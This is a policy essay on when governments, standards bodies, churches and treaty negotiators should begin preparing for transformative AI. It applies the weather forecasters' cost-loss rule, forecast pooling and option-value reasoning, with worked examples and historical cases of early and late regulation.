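Ord thinks everyone should hold a wide distribution of this kind rather than choose between "short" and "long" timelines. In his essay for Forethought he gives two reasons. First, well-informed people who disagree come from different fields and know different things, so a narrow forecast assumes that one's own judgement is better than nearly everyone else's. Second, the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their distributions overlapped a good deal even though their medians were far apart. Ord suggests that pooling the three forecasts would be a reasonable choice.

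Ord also thinks some of the public dispute isn't a real disagreement. One side says the world could be transformed within a few years, and the other says ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on his own curve. He argues from this, among other practical conclusions, against waiting for the uncertainty to clear.

The objection is that pooling treats all forecasters as equally informed and so loses evidence. Suppose two forecasters both begin at 50 per cent. One then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, and moves to 80 per cent. The other sees nothing and stays at 50. Their average is 65 per cent, but someone with both forecasters' information would say 80. If each had instead seen independent evidence of that strength, both forecasts and their average would be 80 per cent, but the combined evidence would support 94 per cent.

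Something similar is happening with METR's work at Anthropic, where a few people have seen material that everyone else has to take on trust. Todd's scoring also supports this, since a pool that gave superforecasters and AI experts equal weight would have predicted slower progress than the experts alone. The remedy is to ask forecasters for their reasons before averaging, give more weight to those with good records and better access, and drop forecasts that predate important evidence. Ord's argument still partly holds, because many people who have seen the same evidence disagree, and METR's staff were unsure what the redacted material meant.

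The choice of weights matters less for the next few years than one might expect. Ord's curve, taken as it stands, gives about a 3 per cent chance by the end of 2027. If an institution treats his event and the one that Lifland and colleagues forecast as the same, and gives their forecast only one-fifth of the weight and his curve the rest, its pooled chance by that date is between 10 and 16 per cent.

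## What probability should make an institution start now?

Weather forecasters have a standard rule, called the cost-loss rule, for deciding how likely a bad event must be before someone should act on it. It compares the chance of the event with what protection costs and what it saves. The rule suits decisions that take effect overnight. An institution that needs years to respond has to adapt it, because its response protects nobody until it is finished.

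### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a local council can grit its roads tonight for a cost *C*. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents will cost *L*, and gritting would prevent all of them. When the chance of ice is *q*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average, while gritting costs *C* whether or not ice forms. Gritting is cheaper on average when

*q* > *C* / *L*

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to 1922 and collects estimates of this ratio for real decisions. For winter road gritting the ratio was 0.125, so a council should grit the roads once the chance of ice reaches one in eight. It was 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.03 for people drying raisins. A raisin grower who acts whenever the chance of bad weather is 5 per cent will waste the effort 19 times out of 20 and still save money in the long run.

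Richardson also compared yes-or-no forecasts with probability forecasts, using predictions of rain five days ahead from the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecasts gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, since each could pick a threshold to suit their own ratio. A single date for the arrival of transformative AI has the same defect as a yes-or-no forecast. It is least useful to an institution that would lose a great deal from an early arrival, because that institution ought to act on even a small chance of one, and a single date doesn't show that chance.

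The rule assumes that users can put their losses in numbers and care only about the average result. Richardson relaxes both assumptions by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. An institution that especially fears an irreversible disaster should act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. The rule also needs reliable forecasts, so that when the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI in that way.

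### When the response takes years

Unlike the council in the example, which can wait for the evening forecast, officials who may have to evacuate a coastal city must decide early, because clearing it takes days and the forecast for a storm three days away is poor. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, modelled this problem with the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. If officials accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 per cent of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places more than 90 per cent. Cutting the time needed to evacuate the larger population centres from 72 hours to 48 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average.

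Institutions need years rather than hours to respond to AI, but the decision has a similar structure. As before, let *T* be the years until the technology arrives and *R* the years the institution will take to respond. The institution will be ready in year *R* if it starts now, and in year *R* + *d* if it waits *d* years. Waiting changes the outcome only if the technology arrives between those two dates. If the technology arrives earlier, the institution is late either way, and if it arrives later, the institution is ready in time either way.

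Let *V* be the value of being ready when the technology arrives, and *K* the cost of starting *d* years earlier than the institution otherwise would. Starting now is worthwhile if

*V* × P(*R* < *T* ≤ *R* + *d*) > *K*

Dividing both sides by *V* gives the threshold, *K*/*V*. This is the cost-loss rule with a different probability. The institution should use the chance that AI arrives in the few years that an earlier start would cover, not the chance that it arrives soon or eventually. A parliament that needs six years to respond and is considering a two-year delay should ask how likely AI is to arrive in years six to eight.

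### Two forecasters

Consider two invented forecasters, A and B, who give these chances for the arrival of transformative AI.

| Years until arrival | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 4 to 6 | 10% | 5% |
| 6 to 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 10 to 20 | 5% | 30% |
| Over 20 | 3% | 50% |

The next table gives the chance that an institution would be ready if it started now but late if it started in two years. The calculation spreads each forecaster's probability for a band of years evenly across that band. An institution that needs ten years would be ready in year 10 if it started now and in year 12 if it waited, so its figure is a fifth of the probability for years 10 to 20. The last column is the average of the two forecasts.

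| Response time | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 years | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 10 years | 1% | 6% | 3.5% |

A's and B's probabilities that AI will arrive within two years differ by a factor of 25. For an institution that needs four years to respond, the probabilities that bear on whether to start now differ by only a factor of two. If it needs about five and a half years, A and B give the same answer, because by then A's probability has fallen and B's has risen to the same level.

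Beyond that point, longer timelines give an institution more reason to start now, the reverse of the usual view. An institution that needs ten years has six times as much reason to start now if B is right as if A is right. On A's forecast, its response will almost certainly come too late, so starting two years earlier or later hardly matters. On B's forecast, it will probably finish before AI arrives, but each year of delay makes that less likely. A slow institution that delays because it believes in long timelines is therefore drawing the wrong conclusion from its forecast.

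The figure of 3.5 per cent can also mislead an institution that looks at it every two years and postpones each time. Five such delays add up to ten years, and the pooled chance that AI arrives during the ten years they cover is 17.5 per cent. The institution should compare starting now with each delay it might realistically end up taking, as well as with the one it is proposing.

Uncertainty about which forecaster is right is not by itself a reason to wait. According to *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, more uncertainty can, up to a point, encourage investment in projects that take long enough to complete, although economists usually expect it to put firms off investing. An institution also should not choose whichever forecaster suits it. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano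 has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not erupt, because experts also find that outcome credible.

### The chance of being late

A simpler rule is for the institution to start once its chance of being late exceeds some tolerance, such as the 10 per cent in Regnier's evacuations. On the pooled forecast, the chance is above 10 per cent for every institution in the example.

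| Response time | Late even if it starts now | In time only if it starts now | In time even if it waits two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| 4 years | 40% | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 years | 56% | 3.5% | 40.5% |

A high chance of being late is evidence that the institution should have started earlier, but it does not show that starting now is worthwhile, because it may already be too late to reduce much of the risk. On A's forecast, a ten-year institution has a 92 per cent chance of being late, and starting now instead of in two years reduces that by one percentage point. If A moved another 5 percentage points of probability from later years into the next two, the chance of being late would rise and the benefit of a slow response would fall. It would then be sensible to look for a response the institution could finish sooner.

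The lateness rule is popular in cryptography, where Michele Mosca's rule of thumb for replacing old encryption is a version of it. The rule needs an estimate of the chance that a quantum computer able to break that encryption will exist by a given year, and surveys of experts provide one. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) surveyed 32 experts, whose answers implied a 19 to 34 per cent chance within ten years, depending on whether one takes the low or the high end of the ranges they chose. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) surveyed 26 experts a year later, and the range rose to 28 to 49 per cent. An organisation that needs five years to migrate, and whose data must stay secret for five years after that, can use those figures as its chance of being late. Mosca and Piani think many organisations may already face an "intolerable" level of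 risk.

Ord uses the example of writing a book to answer a different question, whether a project is worth doing at all. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. On his curve, starting two years later would reduce this to about 71 per cent. A project can easily pass Ord's test and still lose little from a delay, so an institution deciding when to begin needs to know both the value kept by starting now and the value lost by waiting.

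### Applying the rule to actual response times

The median response time was about five years for standards bodies, 6.4 for legislatures, and close to ten for churches and for treaties. The quickest text from a standards body, NIST's voluntary AI framework, took 2.1 years. For each of these response times, the table gives the chance that an institution would finish before transformative AI arrives if it started now, but not if it started in two years. It uses the invented forecasters and two real curves, Ord's and the one Daniel Kokotajlo published earlier in 2026, with straight lines drawn between the points they gave.

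| Response | Years | A and B pooled | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance from an agency | 2.1 | 13.7% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| Formal standard | 5 | 5.9% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Statute | 6.4 | 4.3% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Church teaching or treaty | 10 | 3.5% | 8.6% | 2.8% |

Ord's figures hardly change from row to row because his probability of transformative AI rises at a nearly constant rate until 2038. On his view, a two-year delay has about a one in eleven chance of making almost any institution late when it would otherwise have been ready. Kokotajlo expects transformative AI much sooner, but his figures for a standards body or a legislature are nearly the same as Ord's. They disagree sharply only about institutions that can respond in two or three years and those that need ten.

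The agreement is limited because the two men are forecasting somewhat different events. Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast earlier since then, which probably lowers his figures for all but the quickest responses. The median response times also leave out a good deal. The figure for legislatures, for example, stops at signature, and the main duties in the EU's AI Act will begin more than three years after it was signed. A legislature that wants its rules in effect by the time the technology arrives should add a similar delay to its response time.

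### What starting early costs

*K* is what the institution loses by paying for its response early. This is much less than the price of the whole response, most of which the institution will pay whenever it starts, and for some steps it is very little. Suppose an inquiry costs £3 million. Holding it two years early costs about £0.3 million in interest, and if a third of its findings go out of date, repeating that work costs another £1 million, so *K* is about £1.3 million. A legislature whose earlier start has a 4.3 per cent chance of mattering should begin the inquiry now if being ready is worth more than about £30 million, which is less than 50p for each person in Britain.

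Suppose, by contrast, that a binding law costs companies £200 million a year to comply with and takes effect two years sooner than it needed to. Then *K* is £400 million, and being ready has to be worth more than £9.3 billion. Transformative AI could easily do that much damage, but a legislature would need to believe that its law would prevent that much. The same forecast can therefore justify an inquiry but leave the law in doubt, so an institution should work out a separate threshold for each step it might take.

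Sarma and colleagues explain why people tend to underestimate the downsides of binding rules. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, requirements on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged. These losses are spread thinly and come late, whereas a failure to prepare for a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on someone. They also warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a catastrophic risk.

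Defining *V* properly partly protects against that. *V* is the loss that this institution's readiness would prevent, rather than all the damage that transformative AI might do. *L* is defined the same way in the council's decision about gritting. A small standards body can count the accidents that its next document would prevent if companies followed it, multiplied by the chance that they do, but not the survival of civilisation.

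False alarms can make people less likely to heed later warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds to the cost-loss model the share of people who comply with a warning. If that share is fixed, the best threshold for issuing warnings is still *C*/*L*, but if it falls with each false alarm, officials should wait for a higher probability. Ord has a similar worry that if an AI forecast names a single year and that year passes quietly, people may dismiss everyone associated with the forecast. The danger is greatest for public announcements that AI is about to arrive. A committee that says it is meeting to prepare avoids this danger because it hasn't made a prediction that can fail.

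Some preparations are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and regular tracking of what those systems can do as examples. A parliament with its own technical staff will use them on the AI of 2027 even if nothing transformative happens before 2050. Such benefits reduce *K*. If they exceed the cost, *K* is negative and the institution should begin at any probability. Aggressive safety requirements designed for the next few years make sense only if timelines are short, so their threshold is much higher.

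### If the response time is uncertain

An institution that doesn't know how long it will take should average over the possibilities, as it does for the chance of being late:

P(earlier start matters) = Σ P(*R* = *r*) × P(*r* < *T* ≤ *r* + *d*)

If response times of two, four and ten years are equally likely, the chance that the earlier start matters is 12 per cent on A's forecast, about 5 per cent on B's and 8.3 per cent pooled. Using only the middle time of four years gives 7.5 per cent, so ignoring the uncertainty causes little error here. Slow responses contribute most to an institution's chance of being late, but more than half of the 8.3 per cent comes from the possibility that the institution needs only two years, so an early start is most valuable to one that might respond quickly.

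An institution's response time also varies with the question, as the Catholic Church's did between IVF and AI. An institution that can extend an existing principle, or an agency that already has the power to make rules, should give more weight to its own faster past responses.

### If a late response still helps

The rule has so far treated a late response as worthless. That is nearly true of a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous system, if the system already exists and nobody can contain it. But it is wrong for unemployment insurance, which helps people who lose their jobs after the law passes, even if it came too late for the first wave of redundancies.

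Suppose instead that each year without a response after AI arrives loses a tenth of *V*, so that nothing is left after ten years. A two-year delay then does harm even when the institution would have been late anyway, because it makes the institution later. The next table shows the expected benefit of starting now, as a share of *V*, under the pooled forecast.

| Response time | Only a response in time helps | A late response still helps |
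|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14% | 6.6% |
| 4 years | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 10 years | 3.5% | 9.0% |

When late responses have some value, the order reverses, and the slowest institution gains the most from starting immediately. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 56 per cent of cases in which it responds late, which added nothing when late responses were assumed to be worthless.

In the extreme case the loss continues at the same rate every year until the institution responds. The original cost-loss rule then applies again, with *C* as the cost of starting a year earlier and *L* as the loss from a year without a response. The institution compares *C*/*L* with the chance of being late, which is the chance that AI has arrived by the time the institution would be ready. The lateness rule is therefore a good guide for continuing problems such as encryption. An organisation that migrates two years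 late leaves two more years of messages for attackers to read, even if it would never have finished before the first quantum computer arrived.

Legislation on AI and jobs is another such case. Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for visible effects, such as falling wages or rising unemployment, before providing help to workers. But they point out that benefit systems and retraining schemes take years of legislative work to build, so a government that waits for redundancies before starting that work will leave people unprotected through the worst of the transition.

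The value of a late response depends partly on how fast events move after AI arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could improve one another very rapidly. Governments would then have much less time to adapt, so the paper concludes that many preparations need to start now. That conclusion holds for whatever governments can finish beforehand. It is weaker for a response that takes ten years, because rapid change makes lateness more harmful but also makes a late response less likely to recover anything. This trade-off better supports the paper's recommendation that governments also speed up their responses.

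### If the value of being ready depends on when AI arrives

Being ready in 2028 may not be worth the same as being ready in 2040. The institution can allow for this by giving each year its own value and adding up over the years that an earlier start covers:

Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *V*(*t*) > *K*, for *t* from *R* to *R* + *d*

Researchers disagree about whether *V*(*t*) rises or falls with time. It may fall partly because other people will also be working on the problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that. He assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra researcher adds less when many others are already working on the problem.

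He then asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the quantities he needed. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though it was much less likely to be needed. The result is sensitive to the last estimate, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 among his colleagues. Using 1.4 instead of ten makes work on the early scenario only about half as valuable as work on the late one. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, which assumes that work today attracts more work later, work on the late scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

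Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a reason to favour the middle of the range. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, so two researchers there estimated how good it would be if AI fully automated AI research in each of three years. Both put the value highest for 2035. It was about 30 to 50 per cent higher than for 2027, because they feared that a few people would seize power in the 2027 case, and about 55 to 90 per cent higher than for 2045, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Weighting by those figures would raise the 3.5 per cent for a ten-year institution, whose window falls in the later 2030s, to about 5 per cent. The researchers say that if they had used a slightly different model, or done the exercise on another day, they could easily have ranked 2027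 highest.

Neither calculation is enough to decide whether an institution should start now, but Cotton-Barratt's point about crowding applies to some institutions more than others. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, several standards bodies will probably have published documents on it by then, and one more will add little. But nobody else can pass a parliament's laws or issue a church's doctrine. Parliaments and churches should therefore apply a smaller discount to preparing for a late arrival. They are also among the slowest institutions, which strengthens their case for starting now.

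Forethought expects AI to improve more gradually if it takes longer to reach the level of human researchers, which would also give institutions more time to see problems before they need solutions. If so, a delay is less dangerous on long timelines than the rule implies.

### If alarm speeds up the response

Institutions sometimes move much faster when they are alarmed, as the SEC did after the 2010 flash crash and Parliament did over surrogacy. If alarm about AI grows over the next two years, an institution that waits may take less time to respond than one that starts now.

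Suppose an institution would need four years to respond if it started today, but only three if it started in two years, when everyone was alarmed. Waiting would delay its response by one year instead of two. On the pooled forecast, that halves the chance that starting early matters, from 7.5 per cent to about 3.8. If alarm let the institution do four years' work in two, it would lose nothing by waiting.

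This assumes that alarm helps only institutions that have not begun, which is unlikely. An institution two years into its work when the alarm comes would also speed up, and it would have more to work with. The SEC in 2010 and the treaty negotiators Bennett studied both moved quickly because they already had powers or preparatory work to draw on.

Alarm also has to come early enough and reach the right people, which it had not done in the Senate by late 2026. A rushed response may also be worse. Mosca and Piani warn that organisations that put off replacing their encryption may end up migrating complex systems in a crisis and adding new risks. An institution that plans to wait for the alarm should therefore assume the response time it would expect with its present staff, powers and drafts, and shorten it only as far as past emergencies show it could.

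## When is it better to wait?

An institution should wait if it expects to learn something that could change its decision and will still have time to act on it. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. For example, a company may have a licence that lets it drill for oil now or later. If it drills now and the oil price falls, it can't recover its money, but if it waits, it can see whether the price holds up before deciding whether to drill.

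Rinehart (2025) applies this idea to AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A regulator that acts now gives up the option of waiting, so a rule whose benefits only just exceed its costs is worth postponing. Rinehart concludes that when technology gets ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait until problems appear before closing the gap. He also thinks the gap is smaller than it looks, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, as do consumer protection law, product recalls and past court cases.

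This argument suits an agency that already has the powers it might need. The SEC could hold its authority over trading halts in reserve and use it within five weeks of the 2010 crash. But Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable AI models. It would have to create such powers before an agency could hold them in reserve, and legislatures usually take years to do that.

### Why early laws go wrong

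Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that judges can deal with more new technology than legislators expect. One of his examples is libel by chatbot. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had accidentally printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". On the same principle, a company would be liable if it learned that its chatbot was giving a false and damaging answer about someone and did nothing to correct it.

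Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it doesn't exist until they face a choice. Scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after about a century of interest in the question. Dickinson doubts that legislators know enough about generative AI to do better, and a law makes their guesses binding.

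His main case study is American computer crime law. In 1986 Congress rewrote its 1984 statute as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which was aimed at hackers and made it an offence to exceed one's authorised access to certain computers. In 1996 Congress extended the Act to practically every computer on the internet. After that, an employee who checked a personal account at work against company policy was arguably breaking federal law. In 2021, 35 years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court narrowed it in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for private reasons.

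This law outgrew its purpose, but it is weak evidence for waiting. Congress had studied computer crime for eight years before it legislated, and the same vague wording would have caused the same trouble after twelve. Clearer wording or an expiry date would have helped more than further delay.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives two examples of lawmakers moving too early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, a strong bill on AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another bill to change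 the threshold.

Early rules also have indirect drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that restrictions could cripple defensive uses of today's AI tools, and that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones.

Courts avoid many of these mistakes because they decide one dispute at a time, but they can act only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. Dickinson lists ways to handle cases in which nobody can trace an AI system's error, such as making the company pay without proof of fault. These approaches all determine who bears a loss that has already happened, so they offer little protection against a harm that nobody can undo or one too large for any company to pay for.

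### What waiting can lose

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks the uncertainty about AI timelines is very unlikely to clear until the events are upon us, when governments will have time only for knee-jerk responses. He therefore thinks a minister who delays because the experts disagree has in effect chosen one of the bluntest and least effective options.

Ord's argument shows that institutions shouldn't wait for forecasters to agree on when transformative AI will arrive. But an institution may instead be waiting to learn what its rules should require, which it can learn without knowing the date. The EU's legislators added their chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, when forecasters still disagreed by decades. Ord's argument doesn't rule out waiting to write a better rule, and some of what he says supports it. Large language models did not exist nine years before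 he wrote, and by 2035 different companies may lead the field with different methods. A rule that named today's companies and methods would then be out of date.

People who wait for a clear signal may also miss it. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years. Sarma and colleagues note that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these milestones.

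*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives reasons why some opportunities close early. Early decisions can set lasting precedents. The norms governments are now setting on autonomous weapons could still shape the building of drone armies much later, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. People also take time to learn and to gain office. Most of the politicians and chief executives in charge when very powerful AI arrives will have taken their posts years before, and they may not have time to learn about AI then.

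The last reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Waiting would reveal who wins, but the winner would then have no reason to sign.

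MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that waiting is sometimes sensible. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They think most other preparation takes so few resources that it is worth doing even if very rapid AI progress never happens, much as people buy home insurance before there is any sign of fire.

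A common argument for moving early is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, Sarma and colleagues expect companies to deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators struggle to keep up. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing they could use anyway. This comparison supports preparing early, but it is a much weaker argument for adopting binding rules early, because a bad rule does harm beyond the money officials spend on it.

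### A worked example

Suppose an institution is considering a binding position that has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The position is worth 100 if it is right and −60 if it is wrong, and having no position is worth nothing. These figures are invented. Deciding now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36

If the institution waits until it knows whether the position is right, it will adopt the position only if it is right. Waiting is then worth 60, compared with 36 for deciding now. The difference of 24 is the option value, and it equals the expected loss that waiting avoids. But the answer may come too late to use. If *p* is the chance that the institution can still act in time, waiting is worth 60*p*, which is more than 36 only if *p* is above 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, waiting is worth 30, so deciding now is better.

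The institution could also prepare while it waits. Suppose preparation costs 5 and raises the chance of acting in time from 50 to 90 per cent. Preparing is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 49, more than deciding now or waiting without preparing. It would remain the best choice at any cost below 18.

In the example so far, waiting reveals the answer. The table shows what happens if the institution instead relies on a study that is right 80 per cent of the time, or learns nothing.

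| Choice | Learns the answer | Study right 80% of the time | Learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Wait without preparing | 30 | 21.6 | 18 |
| Prepare, then decide | 49 | 33.9 | 27.4 |

With the imperfect study, deciding now is slightly better than preparing. If the institution learns nothing, deciding now is clearly better. An institution that postpones its decision only because forecasters disagree about dates is probably learning nothing that would improve the position itself, so it has the disadvantages of waiting without the option value.

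The size of a possible mistake also matters. If the institution can make its position temporary, so that the loss from a mistake is 15 instead of 60, deciding now is worth 54. That is more than preparing is worth, even when preparation would reveal the answer. Preparing is better only if the loss would be more than 27.5. A pilot like the SEC's trading pauses can therefore be worth adopting while officials are still unsure about it.

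In the example, an early decision is also immediate, which is rarely true in practice. A legislature that takes six years to pass a law can rewrite or drop the bill at any time before the final vote, so starting work on it is a form of preparation. Starting then has the modest downside given by the formula for an earlier start, and the institution keeps nearly all of its option value.

### Radical optionality

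Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call their version of preparing first "radical optionality". They assume that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They would avoid heavy rules for now because nobody yet knows what such AI will do or how best to govern it. But they would start building the capacity to govern it immediately, since that takes years, with measures such as reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing of models and hiring experts.

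The strategy is radical because its proponents want governments to commit almost unlimited money and effort to it. They think even a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would repay the cost many times over. The worked example supports this level of spending less than it supports the rest of the strategy. In that example, preparation is worth only up to a certain price, which depends on how much it improves the chance of acting in time. Governments also have limited expert staff and legislative time, and can't quickly buy more of either.

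Keeping options open also means preserving other people's options. Winter and Bullock opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in 2025. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the moratorium or soon followed it with substantial rules of its own. Americans could have gone a decade without state or federal AI rules.

Rinehart is closer to this position than his title suggests. He thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and detection requires something like the reporting and testing that Winter and Bullock recommend. Bullock (2026) adds that the strategy is compatible with liability law and with proposals for government-licensed private regulators.

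Supporters of strict rules have more reason to be dissatisfied. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the essay, LawAI accepts that some safety measures slow innovation, and its strategy covers only those that don't slow it much. Anyone who thinks the most capable models are already too dangerous to release without a licence will find that inadequate. Winter and Bullock reply that such people should support these measures anyway, because a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future.

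### Would governments use the option well?

Most people in the debate agree that governments need more AI expertise, but governments have struggled to hire because companies can pay many times as much and official recruitment is slow. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, though far more of the AI industry is in the United States. When Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, a Senate bill to set up a federal programme for evaluating AI had no serious chance of passing.

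Preparation has no deadline, so a plan to prepare now and regulate later can easily turn into doing neither. In the worked example, preparing is worth 49 if the institution follows through, but if it announces a programme and then neglects it, the result is no better than waiting without preparing, which is worth 30. Deciding now is therefore better for anyone who thinks the chance of follow-through is below about one in three. Congress's record on AI makes that low estimate reasonable for the United States, though it is less reasonable for Britain. Political will is also needed at the end, because somebody has to decide when to stop preparing and act. A reader who commented on Bullock's article called this the harder problem.

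Libertarians, by contrast, worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. As an example of abuse, they cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic. They think officials misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks.

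Control of an agency can also change after a legislature has built it up. Another reader of Bullock's article thought that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, which lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, would make it much harder to build an expert staff there.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on which capacity a government builds. In the worked example, preparing is worth 19 more than waiting unprepared, and a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to abuse would cancel that advantage. A laboratory that tests models is hard to misuse on that scale. A power to force a company to change its model is much easier to misuse, so it should have to meet a higher threshold, even if it would be useful in a real emergency.

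Companies have welcomed several of the measures, and some people find this suspicious. When the Biden administration proposed that developers report on their most advanced models, no affected company objected to the principle. Winter and Bullock infer from this that the burden was light, since about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. But companies also tend to accept rules that require little of them. The California and New York laws, for example, require developers to publish documents much like those they were already publishing voluntarily.

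Rinehart thinks companies often seek regulation to reduce their own legal risk. His example is Meta, which supports a federal law on children's apps, probably because one law would be easier to deal with than many state laws and court cases. Dickinson describes how regulation can then favour large firms. While California was writing its 2018 privacy law, industry lobbyists won exemptions and favourable definitions, and large firms could bear the remaining costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

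A reporting rule is useful preparation if it gives officials information that companies had not already made public. By this test, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is better than the state laws, because its reports are much more detailed and some go to the regulator. The larger danger is a deal in which companies accept a light federal rule in return for a ban on stronger state rules. Winter and Bullock would accept federal transparency rules that replace similar state rules, but they oppose letting Congress block state laws on questions it has not yet decided.

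### What a premature position costs

The main risk for a legislature that acts early is that a bad law is hard to remove. Congress took eight years to rewrite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the computer crime law was in force for 35 years before the Supreme Court narrowed it. Agencies can amend their rules faster than legislatures can amend statutes, but Dickinson notes that American agencies now have to do so much analysis and prepare for so many lawsuits that they often avoid making rules at all. A new law may also lead small companies to leave the market. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

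A standards body that publishes too early may impose one company's methods on the whole industry. Dickinson explains that dominant firms often present their internal practices as best practice, which makes compliance hard for rivals that built their systems differently. Mistakes in an early standard also spread into products. If NIST had standardised one of the encryption designs that researchers broke in 2022, companies would have had to replace it wherever they had installed it, which takes many years. The expiry date on an ISO specification limits this harm, but only for companies that have not yet built much around the specification.

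Premature treaties are probably the hardest to correct, because many governments have to agree to the change. Winter and Bullock expect legal definitions based only on training computation to become obsolete fairly quickly, as models that need less of it become more capable. Several proposed AI treaties use a training-computation threshold, and a treaty that fixed the number in its text would repeat California's mistake. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by a vote, and an AI treaty would need a similar provision much more than the Protocol did.

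Churches that rule too soon lose authority. Dickinson describes how the Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art", then, as the Reformation spread, required approval before publication and drew up the Index of Prohibited Books. Rome first published the Index in 1559 and did not end its legal force until 1966. A church that claims its teaching doesn't change finds it especially hard to admit that it ruled too soon. The Southern Baptists, who reversed their position on abortion within a decade, would lose less authority over a mistake about AI. A church can avoid much of this loss by ruling early only on human dignity and waiting to set rules of conduct until people know what the machines can do.

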